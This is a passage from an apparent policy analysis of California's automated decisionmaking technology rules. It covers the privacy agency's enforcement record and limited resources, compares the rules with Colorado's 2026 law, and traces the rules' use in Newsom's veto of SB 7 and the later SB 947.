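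A more generous reading is that the agency did well with limited resources. At the end of 2024 it had just over 40 employees and a budget of $12.8 million, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, yet it completed a long and heavily contested set of rules within the one-year limit. Congress has considered two versions of a national privacy law since 2022 and passed neither. The agency's staff counted only 21 or 22 states with a comprehensive consumer privacy law as of May 2026. The board also seems to have preferred finishing a limited set of rules to losing a broader one, and members said in May 2025 that later rules could build on the limited set.

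This defense of the agency's ability to make rules is fair. A body this small could easily have failed to finish its rules, although Colorado's attorney general had finished comparable privacy rules more than two years earlier.

### The enforcement record

The agency has shown that it can punish companies. In November it announced two CCPA fines within a week, one of close to $3 million against Federal Express (*Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine*, 2026) and one of $1.55 million against Hertz (*Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). In March it fined PlayOn Sports $1.1 million for violations involving students (Cybersecurity Law Report, *CalPrivacy Director Discusses New Audits Division and Other 2026 Actions to Come*, 2026). Many more cases may follow, since the agency's head of enforcement reported hundreds of open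 investigations in September 2025, most of them still secret (Whitelock and Mulligan, *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement*, 2025).

Fines for data brokers are usually smaller. One Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. The fine equals 182 days at the statutory rate of $200 a day.

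An investigator can discover some of these violations by testing a company's website. The agency alleged that FedEx shared information about its website's visitors with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. It also fined Ford $375,703 for making people verify their identity before they could opt out of the sale of their information. Testing a website can't show whether a recruiter really analyzes a hiring score.

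Even visible violations are common. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the privacy policies of all 522 data brokers registered in California, before and after a July 2025 deadline for publishing how many privacy requests they had received. After the deadline, only 9% reported every required type of request, and 45% reported none. The researchers also tested how 250 of the brokers handled requests and, after weighting the results, estimated that 43% of all 522 did not let people exercise all of their privacy rights and 37% demanded identity checks where the law forbids them. One broker made a researcher solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row to opt out.

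The 9% figure is strict, since a broker that missed one type of request failed, and the second check came only weeks after the deadline. There is also no specific fine for failing to publish the numbers. The results on privacy requests are more worrying because they concern rights that people already had. The brokers in this study were also easy to check because they had put themselves on a public register, while California keeps no register of businesses that use ADMT.

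### Finding a tool that a business wrongly treats as exempt

A landlord whose clerk approves every automatic rejection without opening the file might decide that this counts as human involvement. The landlord would then send no ADMT notice, so a rejected applicant would have little reason to suspect a violation or complain. The applicant also could not sue, because the CCPA generally lets individuals sue only over data breaches.

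The landlord's paperwork may not reveal the mistake. Its yearly filing to the agency will give the number of risk assessments for each type of processing, but a zero for ADMT could mean that it has no such software, that its reviewers do their jobs or that it has misread the rules. The landlord may still have to assess its use of Social Security numbers, and the agency can demand that report. But the report may not identify the software, because the board removed the general requirement to identify the technology involved, except for certain uses of ADMT, which this landlord believes it doesn't have.

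An audit is more promising because auditors could ask for the clerk's records, work out how long each file stayed open, and count how often the clerk overruled the software. The agency created an Audits Division in early 2026 and in July began its first examination, of gig-economy platforms' compliance with the CCPA (Captain Compliance, *CPPA Board to Weigh Data Broker Fee Adjustments*, 2026). These companies often use software to assign work and set pay, so they are a sensible place to start, though the ADMT duties did not yet apply to them. In August the agency still listed developing its audit team as a future budget need.

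A landlord's clerk could also report the landlord to the agency, which sponsored a bill in 2026 to encourage privacy whistleblowers. Insiders may be the agency's best source because they know whether anyone reads the files. Without their tips, the agency will largely have to guess which companies to audit, and it has the staff to examine very few.

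## How other states, the governor and commentators have used the rules

The agency's rules can influence other governments before anyone enforces them, since legislators elsewhere need only the published text. People who call the rules influential may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Copying the text. Lawmakers elsewhere put California's wording into their own law. Shared phrases count as evidence if they are distinctive and California published them first. A drafter's own account would be better.
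- Citing the rules as a reason to act. An official argues that California's example justifies a similar law. This takes a statement on the record, such as a bill's findings or testimony at a hearing.
- Citing the rules as a reason not to act. An official argues that they already deal with the problem. Here one also has to ask whether the official would have decided the same way without them.
- Using the rules as a point of comparison. Any mention will do, but it proves only that people know about the rules.

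Colorado is the best test of copying, because it replaced its own AI law less than eight months after California's rules won final approval.

### Colorado's 2026 law beside California's rules

Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024 and then postponed it. On 17 March 2026, a state working group proposed a replacement with strong support from Governor Jared Polis, according to Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026). Sponsors then introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, the House passed it 57 to 6, the Senate gave final approval 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

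The AI Policy Working Group's Colorado draft, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), defined ADMT as technology that "processes personal information and uses computation to generate output". California's definition opens the same way but requires the computation to replace or substantially replace human decisionmaking. The Colorado draft requires only that people use the output, such as a score or a recommendation, "to make, guide, or assist" a decision.

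Colorado limits this broad definition with a second test. Duties apply only when the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, Colorado's term for roughly what California calls a significant decision. Under *Senate Bill 26-189* as enacted (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) notes that this test does not address the role of any human who handles the output. Colorado would therefore cover the tenant-screening score in all three versions of the example, including the one with the trained reviewer, as long as the score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

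The two sets of rules differ in most other respects too:

| | California's final rules | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | For-profit businesses above a revenue or data threshold | Organizations of any size that do business in the state, including nonprofits |
| Decisions covered | Lending and finance, housing, education, work, healthcare | These areas, plus insurance and essential government services |
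| Before the decision | A detailed notice | A short notice, which can be a public posting |
| After the decision | An explanation if the person asks | A description within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and more on request |
| Avoiding or contesting the software | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | No opt-out; correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
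| Software developers | Must supply facts for customers' risk assessments if they trained the tool on personal information | Must document intended uses, training data, limitations and instructions |

Colorado's law covers more software and more organizations than California's rules. In *A view from DC*, IAPP's Washington director, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), expects California's revenue threshold to be about $28 million in 2027, so a landlord with $5 million in revenue and little data could fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's. However, California's rules protect independent contractors, while Colorado's law covers only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship.

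Zweifel-Keegan also writes that California "goes farther" by requiring an opt-out or a human appeal. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a California business can choose to offer the appeal, and Colorado's human review is similar. Colorado companies can, however, use the words "commercially reasonable" as an excuse to refuse a review. The lack of an opt-out in Colorado's newer rules hurts workers most, because the state's older privacy act gives an opt-out to many tenants and borrowers but not to workers.

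Human review also serves different purposes in California and Colorado. In California, it can exempt a tool from the ADMT rules, which gives businesses a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. In Colorado, a rejected person can ask for human review afterwards, and the reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A Colorado landlord gains much less by falsely claiming that an employee reads the files, since the score can still materially influence the decision when someone does read them.

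Colorado companies will be able to make a different argument, that the score was only a trivial factor. How easily they can do so depends partly on the state attorney general, who can clarify "materially influence" and must adopt rules on disclosures and human review by 1 January 2027. In August the attorney general asked for comments on two alternative standards, according to Byte Back.

### Whether Colorado copied California

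The opening words of the definition are good evidence of copying. The working group wrote "personal information", which is California's term, although Colorado's own privacy act uses "personal data". The legislature changed it to "personal data" in the enacted law. The name "automated decisionmaking technology" is also evidence of copying, because most other state privacy laws use the term "profiling".

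The list of exempt tools is further evidence. The working group's draft exempted web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching and ten other technologies in the same order as California's rules. Colorado's 2024 act had exempted much the same tools, so the overlap alone is weak evidence, but someone working only from that act would be unlikely to list them in California's order. The enacted law lists the tools alphabetically, which hides the resemblance. Both states could have borrowed from a third text, though copying from California is the simpler explanation.

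Mayer Brown's lawyers described the change more generally, as a move away from AI governance laws such as the EU's AI Act and toward the ADMT requirements "commonly seen under comprehensive data privacy laws". This description fits the draft's contents well, since notice, access to personal data and correction of errors are standard parts of privacy law that Colorado could have adopted without California's example. It fits the wording less well, because California's privacy regime is the one that uses the term ADMT.

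California's influence on the substance of Colorado's rules looks weak. Colorado's list of covered decisions came largely from its own 2024 act, minus legal services, as Mayer Brown noted. The working group also dropped that act's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management policies while California was introducing risk assessments. If the group had been following California closely, it would probably have kept some version of them.

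Colorado also did not follow California in narrowing its rules. Colorado's law covers insurance and tools that only help a person decide, both of which California's board had cut. Its threshold, a factor that is more than trivial, is even lower than the "key factor" in California's early draft, so on this point the law is broader than the text California's board considered too ambitious.

Some of the influence ran from Colorado to California. The agency's staff had drawn on Colorado's 2023 privacy rules for the human involvement test, so Colorado's regulations already contained a similar idea when the state's legislators chose a different threshold in 2026. *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says the agency's rules "broadly mirror" what state AI bills had already tried to do. Drafters in several states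 have drawn on the same ideas, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the general approach.

California very likely supplied part of Colorado's definition, but there is much less reason to think it led Colorado to replace its AI act or to choose the duties in the new one. A statement from a member of the working group could change that assessment, but it is unclear whether any member has explained where the wording came from.

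### A veto that cited the rules, and the bill that followed

The clearest case of an official citing the rules is Governor Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the California legislature passed in 2025 to regulate employers' use of automated decision systems. He vetoed the bill on 13 October, three weeks after the agency's rules were approved, and cited those rules as a reason not to sign it.

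In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill would have required notices even for "the most innocuous tools" and restricted useful practices, such as rewarding employees based on customer ratings. He also wrote that the agency's rules "partially covered" the use of software to discipline or dismiss workers, and that the state should "assess the efficacy of these regulations" before passing new laws. Six months earlier, he had pressed the agency to keep those rules narrow.

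"Partially covered" is accurate. Both the bill and the rules call for advance notice and give workers access to information about how the software used their data. But the bill would also have forbidden employers to rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The agency's rules allow that if the employer gives notice and offers an opt-out or a human appeal. The rules also exclude government employers and companies below the CCPA's thresholds.

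The law firm Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) observed that Newsom did not explain how much the rules covered. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, written for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, went further than Newsom and described the bill as "duplicative" of the rules. That description is wrong about fully automated dismissals, which the bill would have banned and the rules permit.

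The demand to assess the rules first also could not be met before January 2027, when the ADMT duties begin. Newsom leaves office that month, so as governor he could not have seen evidence of how they work.

Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026 without waiting for it. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the vetoed bill, had introduced the new one that year. The California Chamber of Commerce had led the opposition, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). On the day he signed the bill, Newsom told reporters that "we have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", according to the Associated Press report *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News.

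The new bill was narrower than the old one, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from the signature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a June analysis for legislators, explains that the new bill dropped the notices before use and the limits on customer ratings. The analysis quotes Newsom's first two objections but omits his third, which concerned the agency's rules. Legislators apparently thought they had to satisfy only the first two. Dropping the advance notices also reduced the bill's overlap with the rules, so the third objection may still have had some effect. It was probably only a supporting reason for the veto, since Newsom abandoned it within a year although the facts behind it had not changed.

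The bill narrowed further over the summer. The June version expressly protected independent contractors and required a human to investigate independently before an employer acted on the software's output. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), refers only to employees. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the software must have a human "corroborate" the decision and must tell the employee afterwards that it did so. The human can corroborate the decision using the same data the software used.

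A warehouse company large enough for the CCPA to cover might use software that recommends dismissing slow workers. If a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the company is using ADMT and must give workers a notice, an opt-out or appeal, and an explanation under the agency's rules. From July it will also be breaking the new law, because nobody has corroborated the decisions. If the manager analyzes each case properly, the agency's ADMT rules do not apply, but the new law still does if the software's output was the main basis for the dismissal.

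The new law also deals with the difficulty, under the agency's rules, of catching a business that wrongly treats its software as exempt. Once a worker's case shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the required steps. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce this, with a penalty of $500 per violation. Someone still has to bring the case, and the law doesn't define "primarily".

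Legislators kept the agency's rules in place. An employer that gives the notices required by the new law may skip similar notices under other state laws, but a separate section still requires businesses subject to the CCPA to follow the agency's ADMT rules. This is the most concrete legal use of the rules so far. Legislators treated them as existing regulation to build on, but this is not evidence that the rules inspired the new law, which descends from a bill that the legislature passed before the rules were final.

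### Comparisons elsewhere and the threat from Congress

There is little evidence from other states, and it is unclear whether legislators in Connecticut, New Jersey or New York have cited the agency's rules as a reason to act or copied any of their text. California also sometimes follows other states. In 2026 it became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to pass a law on independent audits of AI, according to WilmerHale.

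Comparison is much more common. Colorado's attorney general collected comments before drafting rules for the 2026 law, published a draft on 11 August and held a hearing on 26 October. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, asked that the rules work alongside existing state and federal privacy frameworks. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that a revised draft would "diverge unnecessarily from analogous federal and state frameworks". California's rules are an obvious candidate for such a framework. But a company that wants two states' rules to match is trying to reduce its own costs, and may have no view on which state regulates better.

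California could serve as a procedural model for addressing the Chamber's other complaints. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for a published estimate of what the rules would cost. The attorney general had offered only to focus early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations." California gave businesses more than fifteen months between the approval of its rules and the start of the ADMT duties, and it published a cost estimate, although a poor one.

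Some commentators expect Colorado's rules to have more influence than California's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will drive AI policy more generally because the law covers several kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt. This is plausible for lenders, insurers and small employers, since many of them will have duties only under Colorado's law. A company that operates in both states cannot safely assume that complying with one law satisfies the other. It could follow the stricter requirement on each point, but it would then have to provide both California's detailed notice and Colorado's automatic explanation after a rejection.

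Zweifel-Keegan credits the agency with the more modest achievement of giving "real substance" to the ADMT clause in California's privacy law, which was "essentially a placeholder" before the rules. This claim about California's own law is easier to defend than one about national influence, because anyone can compare the one-paragraph clause that voters approved with the duties the agency wrote under it.

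Congress could end this influence. The House bill that the agency opposed in 2026 would override state privacy laws in general, so it would threaten the ADMT rules whether or not it named them. A federal law against state regulation of AI might not affect the rules, because they rest on a privacy statute and never mention AI. Their survival would depend on whether Congress defined the banned state laws by their subject or by the kind of software they affect. Colorado's law would face the opposite risk, since it is part of the state's consumer protection act and might survive an override aimed only at privacy laws. It is unclear whether any federal proposal to override state AI laws has named California's ADMT rules.
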